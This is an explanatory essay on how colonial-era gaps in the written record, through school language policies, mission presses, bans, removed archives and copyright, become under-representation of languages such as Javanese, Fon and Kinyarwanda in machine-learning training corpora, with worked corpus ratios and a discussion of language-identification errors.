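# How colonial-era gaps in the written record become bias in machine-learning models

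## Background: records, long tails and amplification

Machine-learning models learn about a language or culture from text, images and speech that people recorded and later put online. The amount of this material in a language often bears little relation to how many people speak it. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers, most of them in Indonesia, but little presence on the sites from which language models learn. Icelandic has a disproportionately large presence for its roughly 320,000 speakers, as Khanna and Li point out in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025).

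*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes a training collection made by extracting text from 4.5 petabytes of archived web pages and sorting it by language. The collection has 1.54 billion words of Icelandic and 138 million words of Javanese, or about 4,800 words per Icelandic speaker and two per Javanese speaker.

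A data gap exists when the record about a group, or by it, is small compared with the group's numbers or with its knowledge and language use. Engineers usually call a language with little digital text, speech or software "low-resource". Khanna and Li prefer "under-resourced". They argue that "low-resource" makes scarcity look like a property of the language, when institutions chose to invest in some languages and not in others.

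### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers supply examples of text rather than grammar rules or lists of facts, and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units) to improve its predictions. The examples are called the training data, or collectively the corpus. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has kept a free archive of web pages since 2007. The archive now holds over 300 billion pages and grows by three to five billion a month. Common Crawl acknowledges that, by its own statistics, the archive has always leaned towards English.

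Software called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of one. Given a run of tokens, the model then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the model has reached the word "of" in the sentence "Reykjavík is the capital of Iceland". If it gave "Iceland" a probability of 0.5, the penalty, or loss, is −ln 0.5, about 0.7. If it gave "Iceland" only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The training procedure adjusts the weights slightly so that the loss would be lower next time, then moves on to the next token. It doesn't check whether a sentence is true or matters to anyone. A sentence that occurs a thousand times in the corpus changes the weights a thousand times, while the training procedure cannot learn from a sentence that nobody put online.

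This first and largest stage, pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples of good answers, and then reward it for answers that human raters prefer. Those examples and preferences are data too, and can also have gaps. The finished model generates text by picking a token from the probabilities it has computed, adding it to the text and repeating.

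Developers can upsample a rare language, which means showing the model text in that language more often than they would if they kept the corpus's natural proportions.

### Head, tail and Zipf's law

In almost any large collection of text, a few items turn up constantly and most turn up hardly at all. The frequent few are the head of the distribution and the many rare ones are its long tail. For words the pattern is regular enough to have a name, Zipf's law. Rank the words of a corpus from the most to the least common, and the frequency of the word at rank r is roughly

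frequency ∝ 1/r^a

with the exponent a close to 1. At exactly 1, the second word occurs half as often as the first and the tenth a tenth as often. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf described the pattern in the 1930s, though *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) traces it to a publication by Estoup in 1916. Researchers have since studied it across one hundred languages, as *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) notes.

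The table gives the shares for a collection of only ten items, with two values of the exponent.

| Rank | Share if a = 1 | Share if a = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.1% | 53.2% |
| 2 | 17.1% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 8.5% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 4.1% |
| 6 | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| 7 | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| 8 | 4.3% | 1.9% |
| 9 | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 1.3% |

The law is an approximation. *Cognitive Limits Shape Language Statistics* (2025) puts the exponent near 1 for common words but near 2 in the tail of most languages, so rare words are even rarer than the law predicts. A steep curve does not prove that a language has been neglected, because grammar also affects the exponent. *PashtoCorp* (2026) gives an exponent of 1.62 for Pashto, against roughly 1.0 to 1.2 for English, and attributes this to the language's rich inflection, which splits one word into many rarely used forms.

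Languages within a corpus also have a head and a tail. In Burchell and colleagues' collection, English has 4.39 billion documents and Polish, in tenth place, has 175 million. That 25-to-1 ratio corresponds to a power-law exponent of about 1.4. At the far end, Acehnese in Arabic script has sixteen documents. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) reports that the successor to this corpus draws on about 7.2 petabytes of archived web pages, up from 4.5, and that English makes up 55% of its 30 trillion tokens.

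African languages are in the long tail of online text, and they are unevenly represented within it. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), 53 of the 341 active Wikipedia languages are African, and together they supply less than 5% of the articles. In FineWeb2, a web corpus that excludes English, Russian accounts for 13.3% of documents and all African languages together for less than 0.5%. Afrikaans ranks second among African languages in both collections, ahead of Swahili, the most widely spoken indigenous African language.

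Facts, like languages, can be in the long tail. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) groups rare knowledge by whether its language, cultural setting, specialist subject or date makes it rare. These categories overlap; the land records of a nineteenth-century Javanese village, for example, would be rare in all four ways.

### The four links

The claim that colonial-era gaps become bias in models is a chain with four links:

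1. Colonial rule thinned the record of some languages and cultures.
2. The thin record made a thin corpus.
3. Training and generation thinned the group's presence further.
4. The resulting models served the people concerned worse than others.

Each link can fail separately, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

The opening contrast between Icelandic and Javanese, for example, shows that a gap exists but leaves its cause open. Java was under Dutch rule until the 1940s, which fits the claim about colonial rule. But Denmark ruled Iceland into the twentieth century, and Icelandic did not end up with a thin record. Another possible cause is that independent Indonesia made Indonesian, rather than Javanese, the language of its schools and national press.

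A language can have a small corpus even when its written record is large. Japanese has an enormous printed literature, but Burchell and colleagues found fewer Japanese sentences paired with English translations in their corpus than they expected. They suspect that the source text was of lower quality and that the tools used to split and clean it supported Japanese poorly. Leaving an archive of manuscripts unscanned would also make a corpus smaller.

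Training does not necessarily widen a gap in the data. Upsampling a group's records, for example, can make its share of the output equal to or larger than its share of the original data.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that performance tends to decline in languages with less training data. This supports the last link, service to users, in general, but the relation is loose, since a model can be fluent in a language and still mishandle its speakers' norms. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, counts training data among the strongest predictors of performance but concludes that more of it does not guarantee sensible reasoning about local culture.

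### Corpus ratio, output ratio and amplification

Two ratios help to locate a gap along this chain.

corpus ratio = share of the training data ÷ share of the population

output ratio = share of the model's output ÷ share of the training data

Suppose a hypothetical group makes up 10% of a population, supplies 0.5% of the training data and appears in 0.1% of a model's output. Its corpus ratio is 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05 and its output ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. Multiplying the two gives 0.01, so the group's share of the output is a hundredth of its share of the population. The corpus accounts for a twentyfold shortfall and the model for a further fivefold one.

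Amplification is the model's own widening of the gap, which appears as an output ratio below 1 for a rare group. If the group had received 0.5% of the output, the ratio would have been 1, and the model would have reproduced the gap without widening it. With 1% of the output, the ratio would have been 2, and the model would have narrowed the gap, although the group would still have had only a tenth of its population share.

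Amplification is barely noticeable in the majority's share of the output. The remaining 90% of the invented population has 99.5% of the data and 99.9% of the output, an output ratio of 1.004. A measure that averages over all users will therefore barely change.

The corpus ratio is the easier one to compute for real languages. Oepen and colleagues report that the corpus of Burchell and colleagues contains about 10.5 billion documents, including 196,000 in Javanese and 2.84 million in Icelandic. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the corpus ratio is about 0.002 for Javanese and about 7 for Icelandic. Neither figure measures amplification, which requires a sample of a model's output, and the result depends on the prompts used.

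The corpus ratio also depends on which speakers are counted. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* plots speaker numbers against the amount of text for each language. According to its notes, one of its two sources mostly counts first-language speakers, while the other often includes second-language speakers. For Swahili, which far more people speak as a second language than as a first, the choice changes the ratio severalfold.

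### Absence, scarcity and outside authorship

A low ratio does not tell what is wrong with the record. Three different faults can lie behind a gap.

The simplest gap is absence, where nobody recorded anything or no record survives. A language's absence from a corpus is weaker evidence of such a gap than it looks, because the software that labels text by language covers only some languages. Burchell and colleagues distinguish 193 language varieties, while there are more than 7,600 living languages. The software must discard or mislabel text in any of the others. If a corpus has no text labelled as a given language, the output ratio for that language is undefined because it would require dividing by zero.

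Scarcity means that a record exists but is small. For example, Javanese is one of the few local languages of Indonesia with more than 10 megabytes of Wikipedia text, but *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (2025) describes even that amount as "still considered tiny".

Under outside authorship, a written record exists but outsiders made it. Religious and biblical sites supply 99% of the documents in Dyula, 96% of those in Fon and 95% of those in Bemba, three African languages in the corpus of Burchell and colleagues. In its larger successor, Oepen and colleagues also found up to 25 datasets with more than half of their documents from biblical sites. These percentages measure the kind of website, not who wrote the text. Native speakers often work on Bible translations, and many of the readers are believers. Still, a model with little else to learn from will learn the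 Fon used in scripture and very little of the Fon used for farming, law or jokes.

Outside authors can be programs as well as people. A program generated most of the roughly 1.27 million articles on the Wikipedia in Waray, a Philippine language with about 3.6 million speakers. That Wikipedia has about 80 active users.

Upsampling can help repair scarcity but not absence. Where outsiders wrote the text, it may do harm by repeating the same outside voice more often. A group may have a respectable corpus ratio but almost no text written by its own members. Dyula has two problems at once, since the 99% refers to a collection of only about 1,400 documents.

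### Language as a stand-in for culture

Most of the figures so far count languages, although the concern is with cultures, because software can usually identify a text's language, whereas the writer's region, beliefs and institutions often go unstated. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) shows why language is a weak substitute for culture. It gives the example of a question in Spanish, which might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in a Mexican village or someone ill in Buenos Aires. The three share most of a language, but they differ in their beliefs about health, the clinical rules where they live and the care available to them.

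Countries are the obvious alternative, but they have a similar defect. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) argues that national boundaries hide the differences within them. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 375 papers on culture and language technology, found that dataset builders rely more on coarse proxies, which are convenient and easy to scale, than on other options such as social science frameworks.

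The amount of text in a local language is still a usable measure of how well a corpus represents the people who speak it and their country, if it is clear whether the measure is too low or too high. After colonial rule, it can be either. A Senegalese historian who writes in French adds to the French share of a corpus, so the count for Wolof understates how much Senegalese people have written. A Bible in Fon adds to the Fon share but contains almost nothing about Benin, so the Fon share overstates how much of the corpus is about the country.

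## How colonial rule shaped what was written down and kept

A written record grows when people learn to write a language, have a reason to write in it, can get their work printed and have somewhere to keep it. Colonial governments and missions made decisions about all of these, and many of those decisions can be dated. Researchers can therefore investigate why a particular language has a small written record by finding a relevant decision, comparing what people wrote before and after it, and looking for a similar language that was not subject to it. Without the second language for comparison, almost any colonial policy can look like the cause, because so many languages with small written records were subject to one.

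### Schools and offices

France and Britain had different language policies for their African schools. In 1924 the government of French West Africa made French the only language of its schools and forbade teachers to use local languages with their pupils. A 1925 British policy paper on education in tropical Africa recommended teaching in African languages and producing textbooks in them. In practice, secondary schools in British colonies taught in English, and many African parents wanted this because English led to paid work.

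*Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that the colonial border divided Hausa speakers between anglophone Nigeria and francophone Niger. This allows a fairly direct comparison of British and French policy. Hausa scholars were writing their language in Arabic script before either power arrived. In Northern Nigeria, British officials promoted Hausa in Latin letters. Their translation bureau held a writing competition in 1933 that produced some of the first Hausa novels, and the Hausa newspaper *Gaskiya Ta Fi Kwabo* followed in 1939. French officials in Niger built no comparable Hausa press. The comparison is imperfect, since far more Hausa speakers live in Nigeria. British policy also left pupils who learned only Latin letters unable to read the older Hausa texts in Arabic script.

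### Bans on languages and on writing

In 1740 South Carolina, then a British colony, set a fine of £100 for teaching an enslaved person to write. It did not ban teaching enslaved people to read until 1834. Writing is the skill that leaves a record, and owners, overseers and courts wrote most of what survives about enslaved people.

Other bans targeted Indigenous languages. In 1887 the US Commissioner of Indian Affairs, J. D. C. Atkins, ordered reservation schools to teach only in English. His order covered mission schools, although missionaries had been printing books in Dakota for decades. Canada made school attendance compulsory for First Nations children in 1920. About 150,000 Indigenous children attended its residential schools between the 1880s and the 1990s, and staff commonly punished them for speaking their own languages.

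The harm to the written record came later, when former pupils did not pass their languages on. *Exploring language endangerment* (Nomura and Ikeda, 2024) cites figures indicating that more than 80% of the languages spoken in the United States and Australia in 1795 had died out by 2018. Epidemics, killing and the loss of land also contributed, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of schools alone.

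### Missionaries and the printing press

Protestants held that every believer should be able to read the Bible, so their missionaries learned local languages, devised spelling systems, wrote grammars and printed books. In *The Long-Term Effects of the Printing Press in sub-Saharan Africa*, Cagé and Rueda (2016) describe the expense and delays of printing. A press cost about 25 years of a worker's wages. When Wesleyan missionaries brought one to Grahamstown, South Africa, in 1830, the type lacked some characters needed for Xhosa, and they waited almost three years for the missing pieces.

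A Wesleyan press in the Cape Colony printed the first newspaper for black readers, in Xhosa, in 1837. By 1876 Africans were editing their own Xhosa paper at another mission press, and in 1884 John Tengo Jabavu started *Imvo Zabantsundu*, South Africa's first black-owned newspaper. Catholic missions did not help bring presses to the region. The first newspaper owned and edited by an African in Abidjan, in French-ruled Ivory Coast, appeared in 1935. The difference between British and French colonies is therefore partly a difference between Protestant and Catholic missions.

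A mission that chose a single language or dialect for its Bible gave the speakers books but left their neighbours without any. Missions also disagreed on spelling. In Nigeria, Protestants and Catholics spelled Igbo differently from about 1929 until a committee settled on a common spelling in 1961. Rival spellings make a small corpus effectively smaller, because a tokeniser splits two spellings of a word into different tokens and the model then has fewer examples of each.

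Cagé and Rueda tested whether the presses had lasting effects. They mapped 723 Protestant missions from a 1903 atlas that also listed each mission's schools, clinics and equipment. Only 27 had a press. They combined the map with responses to the Afrobarometer, an opinion survey, from 19 countries in 2005 and 2008. Missionaries had favoured places with less malaria, better farmland and easier access to the coast, so comparing places with and without missions would partly have measured the effects of those advantages. For their main analysis, they therefore included only people living within 100 km of a mission and tested whether living nearer to a press made a difference.

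A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) in proximity to a press went with these changes:

| Outcome today | Change, in % of a standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Reads a newspaper at least monthly | +5.3 |
| Trusts other people | +8.1 |
| Level of education | +6.3 |

Living near a mission without a press had no significant effect on newspaper reading. The effect of the presses was small. By the study's coefficient, a person living half as far from a press was about 1.7 percentage points more likely to read a newspaper, in a sample where roughly 38% did. The article's text and the American Economic Association's summary for general readers, *Did the introduction of the printing press bolster social capital in Africa?* (2016), both give a much larger figure of 2.5 points for each 1% of distance. That figure comes from misreading a coefficient on the logarithm of distance,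 and the correct one is about 0.025 points.

Cagé and Rueda warn that missionaries did not place presses at random. Missions with a press had arrived about six years earlier on average, stood closer to old cities and explorers' routes, and ran more schools. Cagé and Rueda controlled for these differences in their regressions. They also paired each mission that had a press with one that had none but seemed about as likely to get one. In this comparison, living near a press was still associated with more newspaper reading (7.4% of a standard deviation) and more trust (6.9%), but the effect on education was no longer statistically significant. A 1923 bibliography listed publications from 18 of the presses, and distance to those 18 accounted for the effect on newspaper reading. This suggests that publishing was the mechanism, though they say they cannot fully separate the effect of printing from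 the effects of other distinctive features of these missions.

The study is good evidence that decisions made before 1903 still affect who reads. It is weaker evidence about data gaps, because it measured reading and trust rather than how much text exists in each language.

### Bibles as training data

Machine translation systems learn from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. Ghosh and Chatterjee (2024), in *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages*, recount that engineers looking for such pairs turned early to the Bible, which was available in languages of India, Africa, Latin America and Oceania. They attribute this availability to colonialism, which brought both Christianity and a demand for Bibles in local languages. Because the Bible's verses are numbered, a program can also easily match John 3:16 in Xhosa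 with John 3:16 in English without knowing either language. A complete Protestant Bible gives about 31,000 pairs, and a New Testament about 8,000.

As with Fon, a system trained only on these pairs learns little beyond the language of scripture, often from a translation several generations old. Testing it on other verses from the same Bible hides the problem because the test shares the training data's vocabulary and style. A fair test needs text from another source, and some languages have very little of it.

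Because Bible translations serve as training data, the missions' choices of language also affect which languages software supports. Developers can build a crude translation system for a language that has a New Testament, while a neighbouring language with as many speakers but no Bible gets none.

### Burned books and removed archives

In July 1562 the Franciscan friar Diego de Landa burned many Maya books at Maní, in Yucatán. Only four Maya books from before the Spanish conquest are known to survive, though the damp climate must also have destroyed many. Landa later wrote a description of Maya life that became one of the main sources on the subject.

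When officials move a record abroad, it survives, but different people can read it and decide whether to scan it. As British rule in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean ended, officials destroyed some files and shipped others to Britain. In 2011, during a lawsuit by Kenyans over torture in the 1950s, the Foreign Office admitted to holding about 8,800 files from 37 former colonies. Colonial administrators wrote such files mostly in English, so scanning them would add to what a model could learn about Kenya but would provide hardly any Swahili or Kikuyu text.

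### European languages after independence

Most new African states kept the coloniser's language for official business. Senegal, for example, chose French in 1960, and Mozambique chose Portuguese in 1975. Colonial borders had joined peoples with no common language, which made the European one a convenient choice. According to Smart and colleagues, official languages like these became the main way into law, government and education, even where most people did not speak them. Other widely spoken languages were used less in formal communication, so they had fewer chances to appear online.

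Independent governments could choose to support African languages, as Tanzania did when it promoted Swahili and made it the language of primary schools in 1967. A thin record in an African language can therefore reflect an independent government's choice as well as the colonial conditions under which it chose.

### Tracing the Javanese record

Javanese, with its two words of web text per speaker, shows how the pieces fit together.

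| Date | Decision | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1812 | British troops storm the court of Yogyakarta and take its library | Most of the court's manuscripts leave Java, many of them for London |
| 1917 | The Dutch colonial government founds the publisher Balai Pustaka | Javanese gains printed books, which officials select |
| 1945 | Indonesia's constitution makes Indonesian the state language | Schools, offices and the national press write mainly in Indonesian |
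| 2019 | The British Library completes scans of 75 of the Yogyakarta manuscripts | Readers can see the pages online, but as images rather than text |

The looting of 1812 probably explains little of the present gap in web text, although it is the most obvious colonial injury on the list. Javanese speakers kept writing afterwards, and a colonial agency added to their printed literature. The choice of Indonesian as the national language bears more directly on what people now write online. Indonesian nationalists made that choice for a multilingual country whose borders the Dutch had drawn, so colonial rule is still indirectly part of the explanation.

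A case history like this can make a cause plausible but can't show how common it is. Khanna and Li observe that widely spoken languages with almost no digital presence cluster in formerly colonised regions. Statistical tests are needed to establish why.

### Trouillot and Spivak on silence in the archive

In *Silencing the Past*, the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (1995) distinguished four moments at which silences enter history: the making of sources, archives, narratives, and "history in the final instance", when people decide in retrospect what mattered. He called these moments conceptual tools because they overlap in practice. They help show that silences differ in origin and so need different remedies.

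Trouillot used "silence" as an active verb, writing that someone silences a fact "as a silencer silences a gun". His main example is Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born colonel in the Haitian Revolution. In 1802 Sans Souci fought the French so effectively that they and their local allies had to change tactics. Yet Trouillot found only one entry about him in the papers of the French commander Rochambeau, compared with more than fifty about Fressinet, a minor French general.

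Colonial record-keepers sometimes left gaps without malice. Caribbean planters often did not record the birth of an enslaved child until the child had lived for some time, because so many infants died. They had no wish to hide the births, which mattered to their supply of labour. Leaving them out suited their bookkeeping, within a system that slavery and racism had created. This gap arose in the making of sources, so no later search of the archives can fill it. The removal of files to Britain instead affected the making of archives, and opening the files can at least partly undo it.

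In *The Rani of Sirmur* (1985), the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak argued that archives should be "read", much as a critic reads a literary text, rather than treated as a store of facts. She studied records that the East India Company made while it ruled much of India. They concerned a rani, or queen, of a Himalayan state who threatened to burn herself to death. Spivak argued that the Company's soldiers and administrators were constructing a picture that became "the reality of India". In *Can the Subaltern Speak?*, she wrote that the queen "emerges only on call, when needed".

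That essay is famous for claiming that the subaltern (roughly, a person cut off from every route to being heard) cannot speak. In *A Critique of Postcolonial Reason* (1999), Spivak called this "an inadvisable remark" and added that the rani, with her claim to high birth, was not a subaltern at all. The historian Arik Moran went back to the records in *'The Rani of Sirmur' Revisited* (2014) and found "profound discrepancies" between Spivak's interpretation and the conditions of the time. His criticism concerns her reading of one case, and the point about who wrote the files still stands. It matters for training data because scanning more Company papers gives a model more text about India, but the same officials chose what to put in it.

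### From the shelf to the corpus

Old books and papers reach a language model only if someone scans them, software converts the images into text, and the law lets a developer use the result. Each step favours some collections over others.

Libraries in rich countries have done much of the large-scale scanning. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston et al., 2025) describes a corpus of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, which Google began scanning in 2006. Its analysis covers the whole scanned collection of 1,075,899 volumes. About two-thirds have a usable date, and 89% of those are from 1820 to 1920, when European empires were at or near their greatest extent. English supplies 44% of the tokens, German 17% and French 14%. Icelandic is better represented than Javanese, as it is on the web. The catalogue lists 2,340 volumes in Icelandic and fewer than 848 in Javanese,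 which is not among the thirty largest languages.

Some of the smaller figures are unreliable. Language-detection software labelled 539 million tokens as Nigerian Pidgin, which would make it the best-represented language of sub-Saharan Africa in the collection. It also labelled 652 million tokens as Interlingua, an invented language that dates from 1951, though the collection has few books that recent. Neither language is among the catalogue's thirty largest. Both totals probably come from badly scanned or misidentified text in other languages. Anyone counting rare languages in scanned books should compare the software's labels with the librarians'.

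Converting page images into text also favours the same languages. Cargnelutti and colleagues corrected the machine-read text of about 850,000 books, all in English, German, French, Italian or Spanish.

Copyright then favours old books. In the United States, works published before 1929 were free to use by January 2024, and another year's worth follows each January. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an open English-language training corpus, includes books that are free to use under this rule. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) describe *Common Corpus*, a multilingual collection of about two trillion tokens that developers may use freely. For authors whose date of death they could not establish, they kept only works from before 1884, the year the Berlin Conference on the division of Africa opened. That cutoff would allow early issues of the Xhosa paper of 1876 but exclude Jabavu's newspaper,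 which first appeared in November 1884.

Some corpora accept only material that is free of copyright. This rule makes no distinction between countries, but it favors those that printed a great deal early. Most work that African and Asian writers published after independence is still in copyright, so these corpora exclude it. Many commercial models also learn from web pages and copyrighted books, so we can infer little about them from the age of the texts in open corpora.

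Langlais and colleagues give these totals for selected languages:

| Language | Tokens in Common Corpus |
|---|---|
| English | 969 billion |
| Latin | 36 billion |
| Indonesian | 4.4 billion |
| Maltese | 3.6 billion |
| Hindi | 0.46 billion |
| Welsh | 0.44 billion |

Latin, which has no native speakers, has 78 times as much text as Hindi, which has about 600 million speakers. No indigenous language of sub-Saharan Africa is among the fifty languages with the most text. Colonial history alone does not explain these differences, because official status can give a language a large written record within a few decades. Malta was a British colony until 1964 and has about half a million people, yet Maltese has nearly eight times as much text as Hindi, largely because the European Union publishes its laws in Maltese.

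Most of Common Corpus's historical material comes from American and European institutions. One exception is a set of newspapers from the National Library of New Zealand, mainly in English with some articles in Māori. A model trained mostly on American and European collections reflects a narrow view of the past. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a model trained only on English sources, with 97.68% of the text from Institutional Books. The paper's limitations section describes the result as "one possible 1913 worldview".

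A literature can also be hard for software to use. Bengali has about 300 million native speakers, a long literary tradition and much text translated to or from English, yet engineers still class it as low-resource, as Ghosh and Chatterjee note. It mainly lacks text that is online and usable, a shortage that scanning and better text recognition could reduce.

Catalogues affect which records people find and scan. For *How can we improve the diversity of archival collections with AI?*, Jaillant, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty specialists in Europe and the United States about using AI to describe collections. Automatic descriptions could help people find neglected papers in colonial archives, but software trained on old catalogues could repeat their biases. The study collected expert opinions and did not measure which effect is larger.

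### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Nomura and Ikeda, using the language database Ethnologue, count 2,906 living languages without a writing system. None of them has an official function in any country. Their speakers, like many speakers of languages with a script, keep law, history, medicine and poetry in memory and pass them on by speech, song and practice.

This knowledge was never written down, so it was not lost from the record as the burned Maya books were. No archive holds a copy for a library to scan, and the knowledge may be thriving among the people who use it. Colonial rule could still damage it by killing those who held it, separating children from their elders or banning ceremonies. Such damage is a loss to the community whether or not anyone ever thought of writing anything down.

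Trouillot describes Europeans who found no grammar books among the peoples they colonised and concluded that those peoples' languages had no grammar. People make the same mistake when they assume a culture has little knowledge because that knowledge is missing from a corpus.

Writing oral knowledge down also changes it. For centuries, Mande bards in West Africa have performed the epic of Sunjata, the founder of the Mali Empire, and the story varies with the singer and the audience. Many readers know it from a French prose version that the historian Djibril Tamsir Niane published in 1960, based on the telling of one bard, Mamadou Kouyaté.

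## Counting a culture's share of the training data

A record that survived colonial rule reaches a model only if it ends up in the corpus. Finding out how much of a culture's record did so takes four steps:

1. Choose a unit to stand for the culture: a language, a place or a set of named things.
2. Count that unit in the corpus and compute the corpus ratio.
3. Estimate how often the counting software is wrong.
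4. Find out how the missing text was lost. It may never have been online, the crawler may have missed it, software may have mislabelled it, or a filter may have removed it.

### Languages, places and named things

Training data is usually counted by language, but people often misread the results. Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) introduces a University of Pretoria project that builds open datasets and models for 40 African languages. The 0.057% in its headline is the share of Common Crawl's pages that are in an African language, though the headline presents it as Africa's share of the web. The figure leaves out Nigerian newspapers in English, Senegalese ones in French and everything in Arabic, which accounts for 0.65% of the pages according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026).

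Counting by place would include those newspapers. The easy method uses country domains such as .ke for Kenya, but Common Crawl notes that it cannot assign .com or .net addresses to a region. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used software to read the place names on the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites. This linked 63.2% of the sites to a country, while country domains would have located about 10%. The researchers estimate that 91% of their country labels are right.

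Named things, such as dishes, festivals, rulers and towns, come closer to what people mean by a culture. Someone who knows the culture lists them, and a search tool counts the mentions. Infini-gram, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released in 2024, can do this for open corpora of trillions of tokens. A search for "Chad" will count men with that name as well as the country, and a search for stiff maize porridge has to include *ugali* for Kenya, *nsima* for Malawi and *sadza* for Zimbabwe. The counts also don't distinguish between writers, so a hundred tourist guides can make a festival look well documented.

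Counting pages by publisher gives some idea of who wrote them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supply 7.0% of the Hausa pages in FineWeb2 and 6.8% of the Māori pages, compared with 0.2% of the Chinese pages. Only 2.7% of the Hausa state-media pages come from outlets that the study classes as state-controlled. Many of the rest are probably from foreign public broadcasters with Hausa services, such as the BBC and Deutsche Welle.

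A language's share also depends on what is counted, and none of the figures here are token counts. By the figures in *FineWeb2* (2025), Tamil has 1.1 times as many words as Icelandic in that corpus, 1.8 times as many documents and 3.6 times as many gigabytes. Computers store each Tamil character in three bytes and most Icelandic letters in one, so disk size overstates the amount of Tamil text relative to Icelandic. In July 2026, English had about 49.6% of websites but 40.6% of Common Crawl's pages. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* puts English at nearly half of the world's web addresses, close to the website figure.

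### Corpus ratios from Common Crawl

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, list speaker numbers for 30 languages beside each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl's March 2026 crawl. Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, has about 13 million speakers, or 0.16% of a world population of 8.2 billion. It has 0.003% of the pages, so its corpus ratio is 0.003 ÷ 0.16, or about 0.02. The same calculation for four other languages gives these results:

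| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Corpus ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 8.4 |
| English | 1,500 | 41.06% | 2.2 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 0.05 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | 0.02 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 0.01 |

Icelandic thus has over 800 times as many pages per speaker as Tagalog. Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's low share to the dominance of English on the Philippine web, so the Tagalog page count understates how much Filipinos publish.

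*African languages just hit their highest-ever representation on the web*, a post by a University of Pretoria researcher, reports 294,000 Swahili pages in the January 2026 crawl. The whole crawl holds 2.30 billion pages, according to the dataset catalogue of Purdue RCAC (2026), a university computing centre. *AfrIFact* (2026) puts the number of Swahili speakers at 71 to 106 million. The corpus ratio is therefore between 0.010 and 0.015, depending on who counts as a speaker.

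Ratios below 1 also occur outside former colonies. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) puts Chinese at 5.6% of pages and 14.3% of the world's speakers, which makes its ratio about 0.4. Much Chinese writing is inside apps that web crawlers cannot access.

Rounding makes the small shares imprecise. Kinyarwanda's 0.003% could be anywhere from 0.0025% to 0.0035%, which puts its ratio between 0.016 and 0.022. Labelling errors can distort the shares far more than rounding does.

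### How software identifies a language

Common Crawl uses a program called Compact Language Detector 2 (CLD2) to label the languages on 2.3 billion pages. Common Crawl says CLD2 can identify 160 languages and report up to three for each page. The published shares count only the first language listed, so a page that CLD2 lists as English first and Igbo second counts as English.

Most language-identification programs work from short runs of letters. Developers collect sample text in each language, and the program calculates how common each run is. "Sch", for example, is common in German and rare in Swahili. Given a new page, the program scores each language it has samples for by how well the page's letters fit, then picks the one with the highest score.

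A language-identification program cannot correctly label a language that is not on its list. It confuses closely related languages such as Kinyarwanda and Kirundi, whose speakers can largely understand each other. If it learned Hausa only from Latin letters, it cannot recognise Hausa in Arabic script. Short pages contain little text to classify, and an English menu can cause the program to label a few lines of Igbo as English.

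The sample text used to train language-identification programs can also be too narrow. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) point out in *CommonLID* that for many rare languages the only training text available is religious. GlotLID, a program that covers well over a thousand languages, tends to select religious pages when it sorts the web. This complicates the evidence on outside authorship, because if software finds scripture in a language more easily than conversation, the corpus it sorts will look more biblical than the language's websites are.

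### Estimating the counting error

To measure how well these programs handle real web pages, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues recruited more than eighty annotators, who marked which parts of a page were in a language they knew. The resulting test set, CommonLID, has 373,230 lines in 109 languages and dialects, 78 of which have more than 100 lines.

A program's precision is the share of its labels for a language that are right, and its recall is the share of that language's text that it finds. The F1 score combines the two on a scale from 0 to 100. When each program is scored only on the languages it covers, GlotLID gets 96.5 on professionally translated sentences and 93.0 on Bibles, but 68.6 on CommonLID. CLD2 has the highest score on CommonLID, 79.3, but that covers 68 languages, compared with 96 for GlotLID. The tests cover different languages, so the type of text does not explain all of GlotLID's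 drop. GlotLID's training text for many rare languages was mainly Bibles, so its Bible score is a poor guide to its performance on other kinds of text.

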